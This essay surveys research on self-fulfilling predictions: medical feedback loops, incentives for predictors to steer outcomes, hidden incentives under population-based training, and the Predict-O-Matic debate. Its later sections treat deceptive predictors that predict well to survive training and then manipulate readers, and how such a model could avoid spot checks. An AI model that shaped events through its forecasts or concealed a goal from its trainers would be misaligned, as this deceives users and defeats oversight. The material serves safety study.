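If the forecast secures care, its expected score falls as p increases, and is only 0.18 even just above the threshold. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore 70%, the highest that still withholds care. A forecast of 70% is 20 points too low, while any forecast that secures care is more than 50 points too high. The log score also favours 70%. Out of 100 such patients, 90 die without care, compared with 20 who would die with it.

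Hudson points out that ordinary gradient descent would keep crossing the threshold instead of settling on this answer. If the hospital refitted a simple model to each new batch of patients, a forecast of 90% would lead to care, which would lower the next forecast to 20%. Care would then stop, and the forecast would return to 90%. On average, about 55 patients in 100 would die, which is considerably fewer than with the predictor that has the best possible score.

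The hospital's rule contributes to the harm. The rule makes sense if the forecast gives the risk without extra care, but the score compares the forecast with what happened after the hospital decided.

### Harm from an ordinary feedback loop

The intensive-care optimum arises only if something selects forecasts for their effects. Training may or may not do this, and Bengio and colleagues designed consequence-invariant training to remove any signal that would. But a model fitted to old records can also harm patients while appearing accurate, even if it has no tendency to seek influence.

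Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the centre reserves treatment for patients with the better prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would.

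The centre then checks the model's accuracy using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With only two groups of patients, the AUC is the average of the sensitivity (the share of survivors who came from the group with the better prognosis) and the specificity (the share of patients who died who came from the other group). Invented numbers for 100 patients of each type illustrate the effect.

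| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 75% |
| Specificity | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When twenty more patients die, the model's AUC improves because the model had already ranked those patients as less likely to survive.

The 2023 preprint of the paper contains the general proof, which covers every way the new policy can change outcomes. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the population stays the same, and that doctors now treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. When treatment raises the chance of the outcome, the new policy moves the two groups' outcome rates further apart. If everyone used to get treatment, the lower group loses it and its rate falls. If no one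 did, the higher group gains it and its rate rises. Either change raises sensitivity and specificity, and therefore the AUC. The result doesn't depend on how well the model did on the historical data.

When the outcome is survival, the AUC improves under both the harmful policy that withdraws an effective treatment and the beneficial policy that introduces one. But if a model predicts heart attacks and doctors give high-risk patients an effective drug that nobody received before, the model's AUC falls because the drug works. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw the model. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC, in some settings by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

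"Accurate" here refers to ranking. Calibration is a stricter check. Among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% should survive. In the invented example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% of them survive after the change. A calibration check would detect the change but wouldn't show whether it was good, because an effective new treatment also spoils calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model in this setting stays calibrated before and after deployment only if it has no effect on outcomes. The forecast for each group must match the survival rate both before and after deployment, so the rate can't change. That happens only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment does nothing for that group.

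Retraining, the obvious fix for a poorly calibrated model, can make things worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so these patients go without it and die. A model retrained on the new records gives them a 0% chance. ECMO technology may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital's data wouldn't show it.

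The retrained model has reached a fixed point, in the sense used for the bank. Its forecast is accurate given the policy it leads to, and patients are worse off than before anyone built the model. The records can't show how much worse, because some of these patients would have died even with treatment. For those patients, *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prophecy "operative", because it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. It calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome itself.

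These examples are constructed, and the theorems cover two groups of patients and a uniform earlier policy, a simpler setting than most hospitals. But doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid over-treating patients with a poor prognosis. Such feedback loops don't consistently favour bad outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts death forecasts that lead doctors to withdraw life-saving care with readmission forecasts that lead hospitals to follow up and prevent the readmission. The direction depends on what people do with the forecast, but a predictor that searches for the best score adds a consistent push towards whatever is easiest to predict.

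### From predictability to catastrophe

Hudson and Treutlein extended this reasoning to humanity as a whole. They argued that because life is fairly chaotic, the world might be easiest to predict if humanity had died out or if a hostile superintelligence controlled everyone.

The log score makes the size of the incentive easy to calculate. Suppose a predictor has to forecast which of eight equally likely things a person will do tomorrow. Its best forecast gives each a probability of one eighth and scores ln(1/8), or about −2.08. If the person is certain to be dead, the predictor can score zero, the maximum. The same difference applies to every living person whose behaviour it has to forecast.

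However, the incentive depends on the question. Suppose a predictor only has to predict whether humanity will survive the coming year, and the honest forecast is 99.9%. Its expected quadratic score is already 0.998, so causing extinction could add at most 0.002. Starting from the honest forecast, a small push would favour survival, because that outcome is already nearly certain. The argument is stronger for a system that must predict human activity in detail, as a language model does, because living people are a continual source of error.

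In *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* (2019), Stuart Armstrong describes the danger without assuming that the predictor prefers certainty. He imagines a donor who has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than you predict. The only accurate prediction is zero, and you get nothing. If the donor instead adds £1, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither result depends on the original cheque, and both would be the same with a penny instead of £1. Armstrong concludes that, in theory, a self-confirming prediction need not have any connection to what would have happened without it.

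This holds because the donor's gift follows the prediction pound for pound. Suppose instead that a prediction of £1,000,000 brings a gift of £999,900, and that each pound off the prediction takes only 99p off the gift. The accurate prediction is then £990,000, because the £100 shortfall is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If each pound takes only 10p off the gift, the accurate prediction is about £111 below the original cheque. So a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily far from the undisturbed outcome only when influence is close to one-for-one or stronger.

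### Whether people would go along with it

Hudson and Treutlein take seriously the objection that people would refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast said it would end badly. If a model predicts that its users will take some action and regret it, the users won't take the action, and the prediction will be wrong. Hudson and Treutlein therefore expect self-fulfilling predictions to look good to the people who receive them. They think this creates only limited pressure towards predictions that look good but aren't, because a prediction only has to look good enough for people to go along with it.

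They also give two reasons why the protection is incomplete. First, people may not see that their own action causes the bad outcome. In the intensive-care unit, a forecast of 70% looks like a sad fact about a patient, and nothing in it indicates that a higher number would have saved many lives. Second, an action can benefit each person who takes it even though everyone loses when all of them do. An investor who reads that prices will fall is better off selling, and a depositor who expects a run is better off withdrawing her money before others do, even if neither wants the forecast to come true.

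This second mechanism is convincing for markets and banks but harder to extend to extinction, because hardly anybody gains by helping to cause it. The mechanism would need intermediate steps that each benefit somebody. Unlike a bare forecast that everyone will die, a forecast of war between two states that both see an advantage in striking first might involve such steps.

### How far a forecast can move events

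The other reply is that forecasts have limited power over outcomes. Armstrong largely accepts this for ordinary cases, because real donors have reasons for the amounts they give. Where a prediction does fulfil itself, notably in politics, the situation was usually finely balanced already. Hudson and Treutlein also allow that predictions may influence their own outcomes weakly enough, and with enough bias towards good outcomes, to be safe. The straight-line example in the previous section supports this, since under weak influence the best-scoring misreport raised the event's probability by only about one percentage point.

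Armstrong's exception is a prediction that gives people a new idea of what to do. He imagines the owner of a million-dollar company that makes $100,000 a year, who asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may assume that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction correct. If the answer is ten million dollars, the owner may look for the one project that could conceivably earn that much, cancel the others and put everything into it. In his most extreme example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when they are split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and read as positions in the alphabet, which is a hint to build a superintelligence that would deliver exactly that profit.

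The last example is far-fetched, but it shows that a predictor's influence depends partly on how much information its output can contain, which the limited-power reply overlooks. A single probability about a bank can do little more than frighten or reassure people, but a long number can encode a message, and a page of text can contain a detailed plan. It is plausible that a published percentage has limited influence, but we can't assume the same of a language model whose users follow its written forecasts and advice.

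A predictor can benefit from such influence only if it discovers how to exert it. Armstrong doubts that a simple sequence predictor, or one that has always given standard stock-market forecasts, would suddenly produce a highly manipulative prediction. A commenter on his post objected that a naive predictor could not do so at all, because the past data it learned from would contain no such effects. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually. Ordinary forecasts already change people's behaviour a little, so a system that learned to give the most self-confirming ones would gain experience in influencing people, and highly manipulative predictions would be a continuation of what it was already doing.

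## How training can teach a predictor to influence outcomes

The commenter who doubted Armstrong's story had a strong case for recorded data, because a forecast cannot change an outcome that has already been recorded. If training never rewards influencing outcomes, it is puzzling how a predictor could learn to do so.

### What a gradient update leaves out

Ordinary gradient descent leaves out the reward for influencing outcomes, even when the forecasts can affect them. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast p, waits to see whether a run follows, and then updates the model. The outcome Y is already fixed by then, so the gradient measures how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and Y had stayed the same. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a stop-gradient, after the software operation that treats a quantity as a constant when a program computes derivatives.

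With the straight-line response function, live training by gradient descent would undo the exaggeration that the quadratic score rewards. The slope of the expected score had two terms, 4(f(p) − p) for accuracy and a(4p − 2) for making the event more predictable. Gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed, so its average update contains only the first term, which is zero exactly when the forecast is accurate. For the forecaster with an honest forecast of 70% and an influence of a = 0.2, the expected score was highest at a report of 76.7%. At that report the true chance is 71.3%, so the average update is 4 × (0.713 − 0.767), or about −0.21, and training lowers the forecast until it reaches 70%.

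When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines where the updates end, as it did for the newspaper that printed the frequency of past runs. For the same bank, a forecast that starts at 100%, the highest-scoring report, falls to 90% and stays there. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such updates settle on a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence there is weak enough. The influence is too strong at the bank's 60% fixed point, and updates move away from it on either side.

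In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider such a predictor safer than one that maximises its expected score, because its forecasts are honest and nothing selects the fixed point for being easy to predict. They still think the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence.

Whether training teaches a predictor to influence outcomes depends on how the training algorithm computes its updates. A policy-gradient method, common in reinforcement learning, makes the model try out different forecasts and then raises the probability of those that scored well. It uses only the score each forecast earned, including any effect the forecast had on the event, and takes no derivative with the outcome held constant. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the score that each possible forecast earns and picks the forecast with the highest estimate.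 Oesterheld and colleagues note that both methods lead to the performatively optimal prediction. In the extreme case where the event's probability always equals the published forecast, forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the highest score, so Q-learning ends at one of the two. Gradient descent starting at 50% has an average update of zero, because the forecast is already accurate.

### Four ways round the protection

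Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could still come to influence outcomes, although nobody ran a gradient through its effects.

One way a predictor can come to influence outcomes is through search. If a model chooses among possible predictions by expected score, and its picture of the world includes the people who read them, each score will take into account how those readers would react. Developers might build this search in, or training might produce it, as with the learned optimisers described earlier.

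Selection by something other than gradient descent can also produce predictors that influence outcomes. Hudson mentions population-based training, described below, and economic competition. Suppose every vendor trains its forecaster on archives alone, and newspapers keep buying whichever one has the best published record. The market then favours forecasters whose predictions help make themselves come true, even though no vendor trained them to do this.

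A model trained only on historical data may also generalise to influencing outcomes if it is later used where its predictions affect them. The second forecaster in the bank-run story combined this kind of generalisation with a learned search. Finally, developers might produce powerful models without using gradients, for example by making random changes to a model and keeping those that improve its live score.

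Anyone can inspect a training process to see whether it selects on live scores. It is much harder to find out whether archive training produces a search that carries over to live use, because that depends on what the network has learned. The clearest experiments so far are about selection.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden from one that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. By these definitions, training on archived data gives a predictor no incentive to cause bank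 runs, while training on live outcomes gives it one that the gradient update hides.

A learner that is too small, undertrained or unlucky may fail to pursue an incentive revealed to it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two numbers drawn at random around zero, and its loss is the squared error. The most accurate guess is zero for both, but if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss in the next round. The learner is supposed to make each guess as accurate as possible, so it fails to the extent that it makes a less accurate guess now to reduce its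 loss later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Constant cooperation averages 0 per round, while constant defection averages −0.5. The algorithm is set to count only the current reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour and an agent that mostly cooperates fails.

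Plain learners, trained with gradient descent for the prediction test and REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient method) for the dilemma, passed both tests almost every time. REINFORCE would reward influence on the outcome that the current score depends on, but in the dilemma the benefit arrives a round later, and the agent's updates leave it out.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. Many learners train in parallel. After each interval, the procedure ranks them by performance in the latest round, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly alters the copies' settings. The loss, the rewards and the learners' own updates stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests. Failures became more common as the population grew and the intervals shortened. A larger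 population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice current performance, and shorter intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

The failures also occurred when the interval was a single round, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is probably collecting the benefit. In a population of cooperators, a new defector earns 0.5 in its first round, and the procedure copies it. Each copy earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 in every later round, while the cooperators earn 0.

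Two control experiments helped separate the two explanations. The first replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only for intervals longer than one round, which fits the time-horizon explanation. The second used Q-learning with no outer loop, and the agent again counted only the current reward. If its previous move were equally often cooperation and defection, it would estimate a reward of 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees defection follow defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, so it can estimate that cooperating earns more. In 3 of the 5 plotted runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

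The Q-learning result is fragile. Only 10 of the 30 runs failed, meaning that the agent cooperated, and these failures required a special start. The researchers gave the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without this start, every agent learned to defect. Some failures lasted for 50,000 steps, so slow learning alone doesn't explain them. These failures show that an algorithm designed to consider only immediate reward can act on a later benefit, but they don't show that it usually will.

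Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the cooperator gains no advantage over its rivals. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of plain learners. Q-learning also no longer produced majority cooperation, though small populations with one-round intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

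They also built a toy news recommender, which is closer to the worry about real predictors. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small network predicts which article a user will click. Showing a user an article increases that user type's interest in the topic. User types that are more interested in what they see become more likely to return, so both the mix of users and their interests can change. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, which used 20 learners and selected among them on accuracy every ten steps, and 20 matched trials without it.

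With selection, accuracy rose faster, and users' tastes and the makeup of the audience changed faster. Tastes also changed more overall, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single user type. More accurate recommenders might shift their users more even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than plain training below 60% accuracy and more above it. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at the task before selection can exploit the learner's influence on users.

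Context swapping failed in the recommender, where it slowed learning without selection and did not noticeably change the drift with it. The copies of the environment become less alike as their audiences change, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. The pattern of results also depended on a nearly uniform starting audience and on loyalty changing faster than tastes. Krueger and colleagues call the model extremely crude, and it has drift built in, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a real news site. The comparison between algorithms is more informative, because adding a standard tuning procedure changed the behaviour even though the loss stayed the same.

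### Predict-O-Matic

The learners in those experiments did not model themselves or their users. A 2019 debate on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, was about a much more capable system that might model both. It began with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in which the people around a powerful prediction machine argue about whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story reasons that the machine's answer is part of the future it predicts, so its forecast should already take that answer into account.

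John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that this would not happen by default. A learning algorithm finds patterns in data about itself as it does in any other data, without recognising that the data is about itself. A predictor also can't use its answer as an input, because it hasn't produced the answer yet. Maxwell compares the predictor with a stock analyst who believes a share is overvalued but realises that saying so in a column would make the price fall. The analyst could search for a column that would still be true after readers reacted to it, but plain prediction doesn't require that extra step.

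Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models. If the data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, it would have two copies of the same machinery, one for making predictions and one for representing the system that makes them. A simpler network would use one copy for both. Maxwell replied that training data seldom concern the model being trained, and that a model can reuse machinery without recognising itself. They didn't settle the matter. Hubinger's argument depends on the data containing a lot of information about the predictor, which seemed a special case in 2019. It is less unusual for a language model trained on recent web text, which includes a lot of writing about language models.

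Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced much of the disagreement to an unstated assumption about training. Maxwell had in mind a fixed set of recorded cases, where a self-fulfilling forecast has no advantage. Finnveden had imagined a machine that predicts the future and then trains on what happens, where models that find fixed points would do better. He added that developers might set up the second kind of training while believing it was the first. He also accepted that gradient descent is a complicated case because it treats the data as constant, and he was more confident about an algorithm that tries random changes until something works. Later results from Oesterheld and colleagues support that caution. Live gradient descent tends towards fixed points, but only algorithms that compare whole scores favour the most predictable ones.

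Vanessa Kosoy contributed a small model in which prophecies become self-fulfilling even though the predictor has no self-awareness. The predictor predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. It treats each round as an independent draw with a fixed chance of B. It estimates that chance from past outcomes and predicts B with that probability. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the estimate rises and it predicts B more often. If it predicts B with frequency x, B happens with frequency x + 0.01(1 − x), which is above x until x reaches 1, so the predictor ends up predicting B every time.

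Kosoy's predictor moves towards a fixed point, even when another announcement would be more likely to come true. Suppose B also follows its announcement only 99% of the time. B then happens with frequency 0.01 + 0.98x, which equals the announcement frequency x only at one half. The predictor therefore settles on announcing each outcome half the time, although always announcing A would make the future far easier to forecast. The model is relevant to language models because they too usually sample one continuation instead of giving a probability for every possible text. Kosoy argued that any predictor of long outputs, such as a future speech, would have to do this.

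Demski replied that the line between searching for a self-fulfilling prophecy and stumbling into one is blurry. He described a person who often asks a predictor what they are going to do and tends to follow the answer. The predictor learns which answers work as suggestions, the person's behaviour becomes more regular, and the two arrive at an optimised fixed point without either searching for it. If the predictor foresees this process, it can go straight to that fixed point.

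In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell conceded that a predictor might make self-fulfilling prophecies without being self-aware. It might believe that some other system's forecasts always come true. If it revises its predictions to make them consistent, it will tend to adjust that system's forecast to fit the predicted events, and the events to fit the forecast, until it reaches a fixed point. Operators could cause the same thing by asking a question repeatedly, if each answer takes account of the last one. Maxwell also described a case with beam search, which extends many candidate texts at once and discards the improbable ones. It would discard texts in which the other system's forecast turns out wrong, leaving only those in which the forecast comes true.

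Maxwell acknowledged in the comments that the revision process might not always work this way. These mechanisms also lead to forecasts that are consistent with their own effects, which is a weaker result than a search for the most predictable future. Maxwell's position on what happens by default holds up for gradient descent on records, provided the network hasn't learned a search that behaves differently in live use. Hubinger's simplicity argument gives a reason to doubt that condition but doesn't establish how often training would produce such a network.

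### Language models trained to forecast

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models on the outcomes of real events. They mostly use policy-gradient methods, which could reward a model for influencing the outcomes if they depended on its forecasts.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A second experiment added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was minus the squared error. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven of its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

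In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model also searches the web for evidence during training, and filters exclude anything published after each question's cutoff. It trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, its error was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on recorded outcomes like these can't give a model an incentive to influence events, whichever algorithm is used. Neither can choosing between versions of a model, as long as the test questions are also about past events. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a comparison model trained on 52,183 questions drawn from past news and chosen from saved versions by testing them on 1,000 later questions. Like population-based training, this method selects models by their results, but no forecast could change the answers.

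A forecaster trained this way can still exaggerate for reasons unrelated to influence. Turtel and colleagues tried GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The standard version also divides this difference by the spread of scores within the group, and a model trained with it made 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

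Suppose an event has a 92% chance of happening and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.006 worse, so training should favour 90%. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes every gain and loss the same size, so training favours 100%, which scores better 92 times out of 100. Extreme forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a predictor has learned to influence outcomes.

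Some newer systems train on events that have not yet happened. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives up to 500 questions each evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the answers the next evening, then computes the rewards and updates the model. This is live training in Finnveden's sense, but nobody reads the stored forecasts and reacts to them, and even if people did, they could not change the temperature in Dallas.

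Comparing forecasts, as these methods do, offers some further protection. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes sampling four forecasts for each event, scoring them against the same outcome and subtracting the group's average. If the developers published one of the four and it made the event more predictable, all four would share that outcome, so the subtraction would cancel most of the gain. Training would still reward forecasts for fitting the changed event, as in retraining towards a fixed point. ReMax, one of the methods Turtel and colleagues tested, instead subtracts a learned estimate of the score. With published forecasts and live outcomes, a forecast that made its event easier to predict could score above that estimate and receive a larger update.

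*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) goes further in separating training from events, because its reinforcement-learning questions resolved only after training had finished. This was meant to stop the model from finding answers on the web, but it also meant that the outcomes could not affect any update.

None of these training set-ups rewards a forecast for changing its own outcome. But they expose models to news about markets and elections, where other people's published forecasts have affected events, so a model can learn how such influence works without being rewarded for using it. Developers would create that reward if they published each forecast before its event, to people who act on it, and then kept the model versions with the best scores.

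## Predictors that learn a goal of their own

Scoring a forecaster only on past events removes any reward for influencing events, but it doesn't determine how the trained network arrives at its answers. That may matter once a newspaper starts publishing them.

### Five structures that fit the same training record

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues considered nine hypotheses about what goes on inside a language model and asked which could still hold for a model that can do other intellectual work at a human level. They dropped a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting people requires some optimisation. They also dropped a bare model of which tokens follow which, and a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, because what people write depends on the world around them. They dropped an agent that pursues a stand-in for accuracy, such as correct grammar,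 because they expected further training to close the gap between the stand-in and accuracy.

Hubinger and colleagues describe each of the five remaining structures by what it tracks, which they call its "camera", and by how it turns its predictions about what it tracks into an output.

| Structure | What it tracks | How it picks an output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent minimising its loss | What the training set contains, assuming that the current case is a training case | The output with the lowest expected loss on that data |
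| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | The prompts it will receive over a long period and the correct answers to them | The policy with the highest total accuracy over the period |
| Deceptive agent | Whatever its own goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips in the world | The output that best serves that goal |
| General inductor | Every computable process that might have produced its data | An average of their predictions, weighted by how likely each process now seems |
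| Predictor of a fixed physical source | One source, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" | The most likely next observation from that source |

All five could give nearly the same probabilities for an archive of old bank cases, but their probabilities differ when the newspaper asks about banks that are still operating.

The predictor of a fixed source keeps estimating what the bank's records will show. Hubinger and colleagues hope for this structure, but if readers react to the forecast, several forecasts may be accurate, and the structure doesn't determine which one the predictor gives.

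The agent minimising its loss treats each live case as a training case. If it knew that the clerks who compile the training records had recently started to file ordinary closures as runs, it would predict a run when it expected an ordinary closure, because the clerks would record one. A model that tracks events at the bank would predict a closure.

The general inductor makes the same predictions as the fixed-source predictor as long as the most likely explanations of its data agree. But it never rules out stranger explanations, such as someone simulating its inputs.

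The agent maximising long-run accuracy isn't myopic, so it may make a bad forecast now to get easier ones later. Suppose the newspaper asks every week whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and the honest answer is always 10%. An honest forecast then scores 0.82 a week on average under the quadratic score. A bank that has closed can't suffer a run, so if this week's forecast frightened depositors into closing it, each of the next fifty forecasts could score 1, for a total gain of 9 points. Even the worst possible forecast this week scores only 2 points less than a perfect one.

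The deceptive agent is the only one of the five whose goal isn't some kind of prediction. If a model with another goal pursued it openly during training, its predictions would suffer and training would change it. It could instead predict well to get through training unchanged. Once deployed, it would choose the forecasts that best served its goal. Hubinger and colleagues count the agent that maximises long-run accuracy as mostly a special case of the deceptive agent, because it too might behave well now for the sake of later opportunities.

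### Why prediction may be an easy goal to instil

Hubinger and colleagues argue that deception is less likely for prediction than for most goals, though they don't claim to know which structure training produces. To make this argument, they adapt two scenarios from Evan Hubinger's earlier essay *How likely is deceptive alignment?* The scenarios differ in how much the order of learning affects the finished model.

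In the path-dependent scenario, whether a model becomes deceptive depends heavily on the order in which it learns things. It first acquires goals that roughly match the training objective, while its knowledge of the world keeps growing. It may eventually understand the objective better than its own goals reflect it. Training can then improve the model's score by getting it to use that understanding to serve the goals it already has, which makes it deceptive. This requires the intended goal to be hard to learn, so that the model's goals lag behind its knowledge. If the intended goal is simple, training can correct the model's goals before it knows enough to deceive.

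In the simplicity-based scenario, the order in which a model learns things hardly matters, and training tends towards the simplest model that performs well. An honest model has to store the intended goal, or at least a pointer to where its knowledge of the world describes that goal, whereas a deceptive model can store a much simpler long-term goal and, while running, work out what its trainers want.

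We can write this as a count of bits. Suppose knowledge of the world takes W bits to describe, the intended goal takes another G bits, and the simplest long-term goal takes another D bits. The honest model then needs W + G bits and the deceptive one needs W + D. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a model, deception is

2^(G − D)

times as likely as honesty. W cancels, since both models need the same knowledge to perform well. If the intended goal is to satisfy human preferences, G could be large. With invented values of G = 300 and D = 50, the factor is 2 to the power of 250. For prediction, nearly all the difficulty lies in knowing the world, and "minimise the prediction loss" adds very little, so G could be close to D.

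This removes the honest model's disadvantage but doesn't give it an advantage. If G equals D, the formula makes the honest and deceptive models equally likely, and if G is only five bits larger, the deceptive model is 32 times as likely. Nobody can measure either quantity for a real network, let alone to within five bits. Real training may also favour simplicity much less strictly than the formula assumes.

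Hubinger and colleagues point out that "minimise the prediction loss" does not fully describe the goal. The model also needs a rule for what counts as its data source in unfamiliar situations, such as when there are several possible sources or nobody is left to collect the data. A general inductor needs no such rule because it considers every possible source, which may make it the simplest predictor. A predictor of a fixed physical source needs extra bits to exclude the others. A deceptive model can again save bits by adopting whichever interpretation of the data source would give it the most power.

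However, the deceptive model must also specify its goal well enough to evaluate how well any state of the world meets it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the comparison probably depends on whether the honest model's data source or the deceptive model's goal is harder to specify. They suggest that developers collect training data as simply as possible, so that the honest model has less to specify.

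### Does a predictor need to plan?

On a more optimistic view, predictors will contain learned optimisers, but this does not make them dangerous. A network may search among ways of processing its input and keep the one that does best on some internal criterion. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the network makes bad predictions in unfamiliar cases until further training corrects the criterion. To be dangerous, the network would have to carry out some computations because of the effects they would have outside the computer. When the text to be predicted already exists, this never improves a prediction, so gradient descent does not favour it.

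On this view, gradient descent also gives some protection against a network that exploits a hardware fault to lower its recorded loss. A program can sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells, an attack known as row hammer. A pattern of activity in a network might happen to alter the recorded loss in this way. But gradient descent follows the slope of the loss that the program is meant to compute, not of the number stored in memory. It is therefore as likely to lose the pattern as to keep it, whereas trial and error would keep it and improve on it.

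A predictor could be deceptively aligned even if its only outputs are predictions. During training, it protects its goal by predicting well, because training changes a model little when its predictions are accurate. After training, it can influence people through the forecasts they ask for. Such a goal can arise even if training doesn't reward it. If the simplest network that predicts well happens to have a goal in the outside world, gradient descent may find that network just because it is simple.

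The disagreement is then about whether such a network is simpler. A robot that runs a factory has to negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so the network controlling it must be able to plan. Giving that planner a very simple goal could then make the network simpler to specify. A network that fills in recorded text has nothing to achieve in the world, so on the optimistic view, one that cannot plan there could predict equally well and be simpler. Those who worry about deception answer that planning may require little beyond the abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies.

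That answer is plausible for language models, because the people who wrote their training text make long-term plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect a good language model to contain machinery for such planning, and they think gradient descent could repurpose it. But the model would at first use this machinery to predict what a person in the text will do next. A deceptive model would have to use it to choose its own outputs, for a goal that extends beyond the current prediction. Pre-training rewards only the current prediction in each example, so it doesn't directly encourage the additional step of adopting a long-term goal.

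To be deceptive, a model must also have learned that it is a model in training. Hubinger and colleagues expect this knowledge to help only a little with predicting text, which could lengthen the period in which a predictor is safe, but they don't expect that period to last forever. The knowledge can improve predictions of how people filtered the training data, what machine learning papers report and what other AI systems write. It would also help predict the model's own output if that appeared in the training text, which has become more likely as language models have produced more of the text on the web.

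A deceptive predictor may also be hard to catch. Many of the uses that Hubinger and colleagues discuss involve imagined situations, such as what a researcher would write after a year on a project that never took place, so no later event can show that the answer was false. Occasional checks against real events help only if the model can't tell which answers developers will check and no single unchecked answer can do serious damage.

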